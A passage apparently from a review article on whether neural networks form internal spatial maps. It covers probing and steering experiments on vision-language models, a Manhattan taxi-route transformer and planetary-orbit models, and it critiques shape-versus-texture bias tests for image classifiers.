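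They also tried to correct wrong answers about natural photographs by adding the directions of their position probes to every image patch. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They chose the strength of the addition separately for each image, which inflates these figures, but they report that the gains persisted when they set the strength on separate data. Accuracy on seven benchmarks of non-spatial questions dropped by at most 5 percentage points.

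This experiment is weaker evidence for a layout than the patching, because adding the same vectors to every patch doesn't specify where any object should go. A direction learned from left-right arrangements also corrected errors about above and below nearly as well as one learned from vertical arrangements (33% compared with 35%). Cui and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shared code for order. The addition could also make the model rely more on location in general, without moving objects along a particular axis.

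### Which object is the target?

A model that represents both locations correctly must still identify which object the question is about. In "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", the cup is the target and the plate is the reference. Swapping these roles reverses the answer, even though the scene stays the same.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested both parts of the task by repeating each question with the roles exchanged and, separately, with the objects' positions in the scene exchanged. On a set of controlled photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 89% of the original questions correctly. It answered both the original and the changed question correctly in 81% of pairs when the roles were exchanged, and in 78% when the positions were exchanged. On synthetic scenes, two language models scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and neither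 answered both questions in any pair correctly.

Song and colleagues computed location IDs much as Kang and colleagues had, but also for scenes described in text. They then swapped the locations of the target and the reference by changing the activations at the two names in the question. The table shows how often the swap reversed the answer at the most effective layer. The last row is for the language model on which the vision-language model is based.

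| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Text description | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Text description, language model alone | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Effects were much weaker in the controls, which used random directions of equal length, IDs assigned to the wrong locations, and directions at right angles to the real ones. With images, the rates are too high for erasure to explain. The three rates near 50% are harder to interpret, because erasing both locations could have a similar effect. Giving both objects the same neutral location would be a useful additional control.

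Replacing the activations for the image or the description changed the location information at the objects' names in the question, and often changed the answer. With images, replacing all the visual tokens reversed 51 to 69% of the answers, averaged over layers.

Song and colleagues looked for a code for the roles by subtracting the activation of an object's name when it was the reference from its activation when it was the target. The target normally comes first in the question, so this difference could reflect only the order in which the objects are mentioned. To control for this, they averaged the difference over the usual wording and a second one, "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?", which mentions the reference first. With both wordings, weakening the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than equally large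 changes at right angles to it did.

Strengthening directions computed only from synthetic scenes made the models answer more consistently on photographs. The share of photographs on which a model answered correctly in both roles rose by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and input. A reversed answer can have at least three causes: the edit changed an object's location, swapped the roles, or made a particular word more likely. Researchers need to ask several questions after the same edit to tell these causes apart.

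### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Gurnee and Tegmark left open whether language models use the coordinates that probes can read from place names. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted the activations of city names so that a probe's predictions moved closer to the true coordinates, then used a separate classifier to identify the country from the model's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily as the predicted coordinates improved, fell when the adjustments moved them away from the true ones, and stayed the same when the researchers added random noise.

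Chen and colleagues also edited GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo to give it the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The changes were too small to alter the answer, but the researchers took them as further evidence that the model has an internal map.

A network with no map could show the same pattern. Take the earlier example of a network whose activations contain only a country label u_c, with the coordinates stored in the probes' weights: w_lat = Σ lat_c · u_c for latitude and w_lon = Σ lon_c · u_c for longitude. Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires means lowering the latitude by about 70 degrees and the longitude by about 198. If the researcher reduces the squared error of the two probes, the first step adds a multiple of

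−70 · w_lat − 198 · w_lon

to the activation. The label for country c therefore changes in proportion to

−70 · lat_c − 198 · lon_c

Countries in the west generally gain units and those in the east lose them. Argentina, with average coordinates of 35° south and 63° west, gains about 14,900, while Japan, at 36° north and 137° east, loses about 29,600.

In another test, GPT-Neo had to complete the sentence "... is located in the country of" after a city's name. Moving the coordinates closer to the truth raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could add little. But pushing an activation further and further from the correct prediction can also take it far outside the normal range, and they report no random push of the same size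 for this test. The result shows that the edit can stop the model from naming the right country, but it doesn't show that the model works out the country from coordinates.

Moving a city within its own country would be a better test. If an edit moves Lyon north towards Lille, the model should still place Lyon in France, but the distances and directions it gives to Paris, Marseille and Geneva should all change to match the new position.

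### What does a world model require?

There is no generally accepted definition of a world model. Spies and colleagues use one by the philosophers Millière and Buckner, which requires representations that preserve the structure of an environment and causally affect what the network does. Tehenan and colleagues define a spatial world model more formally as a three-dimensional space, a set of objects and a position for each object. They also require opposite relations to correspond to opposite directions, independent relations to be at right angles, and complex relations to be sums of simple ones. These conditions concern only structure. The steering experiment by Tehenan and colleagues was meant to test whether the model uses that structure.

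Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why structure is not enough. Two things correspond structurally if the relations among the parts of one match the relations among the parts of the other. Such correspondences are so common that almost anything would count as a representation if they were sufficient. On the account that Williams examines, three further conditions apply:

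- The system performs some task, such as finding its way to a place.
- The outcome depends on a component whose structure resembles the relevant part of the world.
- Success depends on how close the resemblance is.

Williams also warns that a network's activations may resemble the world only because they resemble something else that resembles it, such as patterns in text. If those patterns explain the network's success more directly, that success is not evidence that the network represents the world.

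This raises an objection to how Chen and colleagues scored their interventions. They counted an intervention as a success when the classifier or the model named the right country. For a model trained on text, that task requires only associating each city's name with its country's name. The classifier's accuracy did rise as the decoded coordinates improved, which resembles the third condition, but the same edits would also have strengthened a country label. Meeting the condition convincingly would require a task that depends on the layout itself, such as ordering cities by their distance from Lyon. Williams considers it a real possibility that models trained only on text represent the world. Gradually distorting the supposed map would be a direct test, because a model that relies on it should make larger errors as the distortion grows, and the errors should match the distorted distances.

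## Do navigation errors show that a model's internal map is wrong?

If a network relies on a distorted map, its errors should match the distortion, but errors don't necessarily mean that the map is distorted. The best test case is a transformer trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, because two research teams studied the same network and disagreed about what its errors meant.

### Taxi rides as lists of turns

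Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street connections. They wrote each ride as a sequence made up of codes for the origin and destination, turns such as "N NW E", and an end marker. They then trained transformers to predict the next item in these sequences, without giving them coordinates or the map.

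One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, a second from 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks. In all three, the most probable next turn followed a real street almost 100% of the time.

However, a model's ability to produce legal next turns is weak evidence that it has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A column is a legal move until it is full, so a program that chose columns at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

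### Two routes to the same corner

Their own tests cover turns further ahead. Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination on a regular grid of streets. One drives north and then east, the other drives east and then north, and they end up at the same corner. From there, any list of turns that is legal for one taxi is also legal for the other.

The compression test checks whether the network treats the routes "N E" and "E N" alike. It samples continuations after "N E" and checks whether the network also accepts them after "E N", meaning that it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the network accepts even one continuation after "N E" but not after "E N".

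The distinction test uses routes that end at different corners. A third taxi that drives north twice ends up somewhere else. Both corners may have a street going east, so a single turn east might not distinguish them, but "E S" could be legal from one and impossible from the other. The test compares the continuations that separate the corners according to the network with those that actually separate them. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that the network finds.

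| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network was nearly perfect at telling different intersections apart, but it failed the compression test half the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 99% of cases.

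### Drawing a map from the network's routes

Vafa and colleagues also had the random-walk network generate routes between 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of intersections, then used an algorithm to draw a street map that fit those routes. They gave the algorithm the locations of the intersections, and it added a false street only when the routes required it. The resulting map looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

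A network with a correct map could still make occasional mistakes. To test whether such mistakes could explain the result, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real city than the one drawn from the network's routes, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

The detour test sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a route to the destination. In one version, the replacement was the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The shortest-route network then completed 99% of rides with no detours, 66% when detours replaced 1% of turns, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network was much more robust, completing 93% of rides when detours replaced half the turns, but only 51% when they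 replaced three quarters.

### Intersections and streets inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, opened up the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations from many rides at the moment the taxi was there, and subtracted the average over all intersections:

u_v = c_v − c̄

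They then assigned each activation from new rides to the intersection whose average activation was nearest. At layer 18 of 48, this picked the correct intersection 99.7% of the time. A linear fit also predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the fit from their vectors, with an R² of 0.988. An untrained copy of the network reached about 0.5, perhaps because rides through neighbouring intersections share many origins and destinations.

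Decoding alone adds little to the earlier probe result, so the main evidence comes from an edit that Beckmann and colleagues call teleportation. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi had arrived at X, they changed the activation at layer 11 to

h ← h + 1.5 · u_T − 1.5 · u_X

and checked whether the network now chose the move that leads from T to the goal. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the vectors of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94% of the intersections they could test.

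The 93% success rate suggests that the network combines the new position with the location of the goal. If the vector for T only promoted the moves that are legal at T, the edit would produce the right move roughly half the time, because intersections have about two exits on average.

The streets are harder to test because the network has to represent where each one leads, as well as which turns are legal. When the researchers passed an intersection's average activation directly to the network's output stage, the output favoured exactly the legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To find out where the streets lead, they inserted the vector for one intersection, supplied a turn, and recorded which intersection's vector grew most at the next step. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes that predicted the next intersection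 during ordinary rides were right for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections left out of the fit, compared with 0.03% after shuffling the targets.

The network appears to update its position from its own recent estimates rather than work it out from the full list of turns each time. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position codes at earlier steps reduced the accuracy of decoding the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. When only the last six codes were left in place, accuracy was 91.7%.

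### A compass for the goal

An accurate map of the streets is not enough to reach a destination, because most legal turns from a given corner don't lead towards it. Beckmann and colleagues grouped activations into 16 bins by the direction of the goal from the current intersection, and combined the average of each bin into a two-dimensional plane. An activation's angle in this plane predicted the direction of the goal with a median error of 18 degrees. They call this code the goal compass.

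Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. On rides to goals 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut the success rate from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane instead changed almost nothing.

A test of legal turns would therefore miss the loss of the compass. The compass is also better evidence of geometry than the street connections, because a list of adjoining intersections doesn't directly give the direction of a place 30 moves away. By contrast, the researchers did not show that the network uses the decodable latitudes and longitudes.

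### How a correct map can produce an illegal turn

TaxiGPT represents thousands of intersections in activations of 1,600 numbers, so the intersections' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this sharing of dimensions superposition. The vectors are packed more tightly than necessary, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

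The packing makes it possible to confuse two intersections. Suppose the activation contains w · u_T + n, where u_T is now scaled to length 1, w is the strength of the signal for the true intersection T, and n is noise. A wrong intersection v, at an angle θ from T, gets a higher score than T when

n · u_v − n · u_T > w · (1 − cos θ)

For an angle of 48 degrees, the right-hand side is about a third of w. When w is 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals, the noise terms must differ by about 170 to put the wrong intersection ahead. When w is 171, the median in the most severe failures, a difference of 57 is enough. That is close to the typical noise they measured even in mild errors.

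Most such errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. If the network confuses two intersections that both have exits to the north and east, its next turn will still be legal, and it can then use its recent positions to correct the mistake. But when the signal is weaker, the network can also confuse less similar intersections. If the taxi is at an intersection with no street north and the network's activation points to one with a street north, the network may output "N". Anyone reconstructing a map from its routes would then draw a street that doesn't exist, even though the network stores the exits of both intersections correctly.

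The signal weakened most on rides unlike those in the training data. Vafa and colleagues had picked origins and destinations at random for their map, so the two were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides. Beckmann and colleagues found that TaxiGPT made an illegal move on 8.5% of these random rides. Of these errors, 57% happened after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 5.4% of all positions in the test but only 0.1% of those in rides like the training data.

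These findings weaken the control for the reconstructed map. The control makes random changes to correct routes, which imitates errors that are equally likely anywhere. But TaxiGPT's errors cluster in difficult parts of long rides and depend on which intersections it confuses. The model could still have a correct map and make systematic errors about where the taxi is.

### Repairing the position signal

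To test this diagnosis, Beckmann and colleagues first weakened the position signal and added noise at moments when TaxiGPT had located itself correctly, and it began to make illegal moves. They then tried to repair real failures just before each illegal move. The table shows how much of the probability of illegal moves each repair removed.

| What had gone wrong | Share of illegal moves | Remove strongest wrong intersection | Remove all position noise | Strengthen true position |
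|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a fairly similar vector was strongest | 25% | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| The true intersection was strongest, but wrong ones still affected the output | 24% | – | 90% | – |
| The true signal was very weak and an unrelated intersection was strongest | 29% | 34% | 63% | 75% |
| A signal to stop was active far from the goal, along with high noise | 16% | – | 74% | – |

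Most of the remaining illegal moves were unlucky random draws of turns to which the network had given very little probability.

Adding the vector of the correct intersection after every move also helped on complete rides. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The detour test again forced the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time. Individual forced turns didn't noticeably disturb the position signal, but many together pushed the taxi onto long, improbable routes where the signal was weak.

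The repairs give the network information that it had partly lost, and the vector for an intersection directly promotes the legal turns there. An improvement is therefore good evidence that the network had trouble locating itself, but it doesn't independently measure the map's accuracy. The separate tests of where the streets lead are a better measure of accuracy. Even with continuous reinforcement, 28% of detour rides were unsuccessful.

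### Failing the compression test from the right corner

The compression test is meant to check whether TaxiGPT recognises when two routes end at the same corner. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of such routes and could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Failing the test therefore may not mean that the model doesn't recognise the shared corner.

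What fails is the journey that follows. The test samples 30 continuations, and a single turn below the 1% threshold in any of them fails the pair. Suppose each turn independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below it. If the continuations are 17 moves long, a pair will pass with probability

0.999^(30 × 17) ≈ 0.60

but if they are 85 moves long, the probability is only 0.08. The two routes are equally well matched in both cases.

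Beckmann and colleagues ran this comparison on the network itself. They kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. As the distance to the goal increased from 1 to 4 moves to more than 60, the median length of the continuations rose from 17 to 85 moves, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Across all distances, both routes still decoded to the correct corner in 419 of 420 cases.

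A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal moves. The test measures whether the network treats two routes alike, so a network can score well by making the same mistakes after both.

### What remains of the original conclusion

By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a network has recovered Manhattan's map only if it accepts exactly the legal continuations from every intersection. TaxiGPT's outputs don't meet this standard, whatever its activations contain. Anyone using it for directions would have good reason to worry, since it made an illegal move on about a quarter of rides with frequent adversarial detours. The later analysis contradicts the separate claim that these failures reveal an incoherent map inside the network.

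It also supports the original verdict more strongly for the two networks trained on shortest routes. With the averaging method, Beckmann and colleagues reliably decoded only 13% and 17% of intersections in these networks, compared with 99.6% in TaxiGPT. Their probes found the next intersection for 24% and 12% of legal turns. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a trained probe read the position from the first network much more accurately than the averages did. But editing the position worked even less often with that probe's vectors than with the averages. There is therefore little evidence that these networks contain a map as good as TaxiGPT's, although they do have a goal compass that affects their routes.

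Better training can reduce the errors. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With random detours on three quarters of turns, 85% of rides were valid under ordinary training, compared with 74% for the original network. When the network was also trained to predict its own next activation, 95% were valid, and the false streets in its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local.

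Predicting several moves at once improved compression in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), but not in the experiments by Teoh and colleagues. Compression scores are hard to compare between papers. Teoh and colleagues reported 0.65 for their ordinary network, while Beckmann and colleagues got 0.52 for the released version with the original test code.

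These smaller networks made fewer errors than TaxiGPT, although their maps were only about as good. The main difference was how often each network misrepresented its current position. On test rides, the most strongly represented intersection was wrong at 1.5% of TaxiGPT's steps, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary small network and 0.2% for the one that also predicted its next activation.

### Judging a map by what a network learns next

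Another way to look for a map is to teach the network something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network generalises from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when several would fit the data.

Their simplest spatial example is a line with five positions, on which a walker can step left, step right or stay. A network first learns to predict legal moves. The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 examples of walks with the label of their final position. If the network organises what it learns by position, it should give the same label to all walks that end in the same place. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and compute two scores:

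respecting state = Pr[m(x) = m(x′)] for walks that end in the same position

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′)] for walks that end in different positions

Here m(x) is the label the network gives to walk x. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. They did the same for Othello, with boards instead of positions. The LSTM in the table is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory.

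| Network | Line, same position | Line, different positions | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on Othello moves did not make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. The probe tests whether the board guides what the network learns next from very little data, so this result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that such a network can use a board to choose legal moves. In a separate test, the trained transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without the training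 on moves, so it did have useful information about the board.

### Grouping places by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group positions by which moves are legal next. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. On the line, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five types of network they tested showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the Othello board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real ones.

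On the line, a network that merely confused nearby positions would show this pattern too. The three middle positions share the same legal moves, while each end has its own set. Middle positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, while positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common than boards with different legal moves. A fairer test would compare pairs that are equally far apart, such as positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3.

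The two explanations are easier to separate in Manhattan, because corners with the same exits occur all over the city. Beckmann and colleagues sorted TaxiGPT's intersection vectors into 104 clusters and found that these matched the sets of legal turns much better than they matched geographical areas (0.57 compared with 0.19, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). So legal moves shape how this network arranges its intersections. But the network can still distinguish individual intersections, and the grouping makes many of its position errors harmless. A network can therefore group places by their legal moves and still have an accurate map.

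### Planets without Newton's law

In one test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. A simple method given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses recovered the correct law each time.

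A network can accurately predict where planets go from the shape of their orbits, without calculating forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge of both orbit shapes and forces. They traced part of the original failure to how the network received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. Even after training, these vectors predicted the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points.

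Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates with some added noise. The result depended on how many past positions the network could use:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer history made better predictions, although it represented forces less precisely. So its failure to represent Newton's law exactly is not evidence that it missed the geometry of the orbit. But these are decoding results. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the decoded quantities, and they did not repeat the inductive bias probe. Their simulated suns also all have the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, whereas in the original experiment it also depended on the masses.

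### Asking a model to write down its map

Researchers usually can't inspect the activations of large commercial models, but they can ask the models for a map. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects, through either text descriptions or images. After every step, the model had to write down the coordinates and orientation of each object it had seen.

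With text, the final maps of both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 80%. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 32% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 52%. Later maps misplaced some objects that earlier ones had placed correctly. When the researchers secretly moved objects after the exploration, the models often kept reporting the old positions even after seeing the new ones, especially with images. Both models answered about 95% of the spatial questions correctly when given the true map, so most of their errors came from building the map rather than using it.

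A written map is an output, like TaxiGPT's routes. A model could make mistakes when converting its internal representation into coordinates, or it could answer questions without using the map it writes. The errors show that these two 2025 models could not reliably report a layout, but locating the fault would require access to their activations.

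## What can make a test of geometry against surface cues misleading?

Most of TaxiGPT's illegal turns happened because the model lost track of the taxi on unfamiliar rides, although they looked like signs of a bad map. Tests that compare layout with surface cues can mislead in similar ways. The test that researchers have repeated and criticised most compares shape with texture in object recognition. Shape is a simple kind of layout, since it is the arrangement of an object's contours and parts, and texture, such as fur or wrinkled skin, is a surface cue.

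### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the contours of one picture and repaints its surfaces with the patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures, five for each pairing of shape and texture from 16 object categories, and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

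Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same pictures. All were convolutional networks, which start from small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine them into larger ones, and all had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The measure was

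shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the picture's shape and n_texture the number that match its texture. Other answers don't count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks' scores ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, the network that later studies used most, scored 22.1%. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%, so the preference for texture depended on the training images and was not built into the network's design.

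### Two models with a shape bias of 75%

Suppose one model gives 30 shape answers and 10 texture answers to 100 pictures, while another gives 60 and 20. Their scores are

30 / (30 + 10) = 75% and 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

although the second recognises twice as many shapes. The first gives an answer that matches neither cue for 60 of the pictures. A model can also improve its score without getting better at shapes. If it goes from 30 shape and 30 texture answers to 30 and 10, its shape bias rises from 50% to 75% because it has become worse at textures.

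*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often convolutional networks' answers matched the shape or the texture in the original pictures. When any ImageNet category was allowed, an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so three quarters matched neither. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the categories and 40% with the restricted list, a difference almost as large as that between the highest and lowest shape biases of the four original networks.

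### Clocks in the clock texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the textures in Geirhos and colleagues' test still contain shapes. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many clocks or many bottles side by side as textures. A network that answers "clock" may have recognised the shape of a small clock.

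Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the image contains more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. Geirhos and colleagues had avoided this problem in one version by cutting the object's silhouette out of a texture and leaving the background white. People still preferred shape in that version, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, which supports the objection.

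The third objection is that the icons people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which could have encouraged people to answer by shape. The icons can't explain what the networks did, but they may have widened the gap between networks and people.

People may also have chosen shape because they couldn't recognise the texture. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in these pictures, people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. A conflict test compares two cues fairly only if they are about equally easy to recognise.

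### Preferring a cue and needing it

A conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue a model follows when two cues disagree. In ordinary photographs, where the cues agree, we may instead want to measure the model's reliance on each cue, meaning how much worse it would do without that cue.

Two imaginary networks each recognise a cat if the evidence for "cat" adds up to more than 3 points. In network A, a cat's shape contributes 4 points and its texture 5. In network B, the shape contributes 2 and the texture 4.

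| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's shape with another animal's texture | follows texture (5 against 4) | follows texture (4 against 2) |
| Cat without its texture | right (4 points) | wrong (2 points) |
| Cat without its shape | right (5 points) | right (4 points) |

Both networks have a shape bias of zero, but only B needs texture to recognise a cat. A weak test could miss this dependence. If blurring the picture removes only half of the texture's contribution, B still has 2 + 2 = 4 points and gives the right answer.

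A vision model that follows an object's height in the picture when height and perspective conflict may still judge depth well when the two objects being compared are at the same height.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by suppressing one at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

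| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more performance from the finer shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They also found that the result depends on the task, with networks trained on medical images relying more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images relying more on texture.

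But the finding is more about the parts of objects than their arrangement. People lost only 3% of their accuracy when the nine pieces of a photograph were shuffled, so recognising these objects hardly requires knowing where the parts go. A network that does well on shuffled photographs may still be able to use the arrangement when a task requires it.

### Was the damage equal?

Comparing the loss from shuffling with the loss from smoothing assumes that both remove a similar amount of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on the same scale. They described every image by hand-designed measurements of its patterns, reduced these to at most 512 numbers, and found the directions that best separated the 16 categories. Their measure of damage, the Semantic Degradation Index,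 is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original, with J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

The SDI is 0 if the alteration leaves the categories as distinct as before, and approaches 1 as they merge. Jiang and colleagues used an ordinary blur to alter texture and a smooth warping of the image to alter shape. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

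The two teams also altered the images differently, and this, rather than matching, may have reversed the result. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each alteration, four of Jiang and colleagues' five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Burgert and colleagues' measurements indicate that a blur of that strength damages edges more than their own filter does, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture could come from damaged shape.

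The SDI has a statistical problem too. Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 unaltered images to find the separating directions and to calculate J_original. With 512 numbers per image, such a fit would separate the categories even if the labels were random. On average, about 64% (512/799) of the variance along each direction would still lie between categories. Some of J_original is therefore probably a chance fit, which almost any alteration would spoil, even one that removed no useful information. Finding the directions on some images and measuring J on others would avoid this.

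Neither study settles which cue these networks rely on more. The answer seems to depend on how the researcher removes each cue, and perhaps no method removes one without affecting the other. The results for individual alterations are more reliable. For example, a 6-by-6 shuffle greatly reduced ResNet-50's accuracy but reduced CLIP's much less.

### Textures in unaltered photographs

*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) studies the influence of texture without altering the photographs. The researchers first recorded how a network classified thousands of images that showed only a texture. For each ordinary photograph, they then found the texture whose typical classifications were most similar to the network's output. Accuracy was up to 66% higher when a photograph had the most common texture for its category than when it had another. Over 90% of the photographs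 that networks confidently misclassified had a texture other than the usual one for their true category.

This is some evidence against Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but the method is partly circular. Suppose a network mistakes a dragonfly on a wire fence for a honeycomb. Its output then resembles its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method assigns the photograph such a texture. A misclassified photograph will therefore tend to get a texture that matches the network's wrong answer, whatever caused the mistake. In a check on ordinary photographs, people chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Having people label the textures of the misclassified photographs without seeing the network's answers would avoid the circularity.

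### The same pieces, two objects

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that doesn't require removing or weighing cues. An image generator was used to make 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A model gets a point only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, a model that guessed would score about 1% (1/81).

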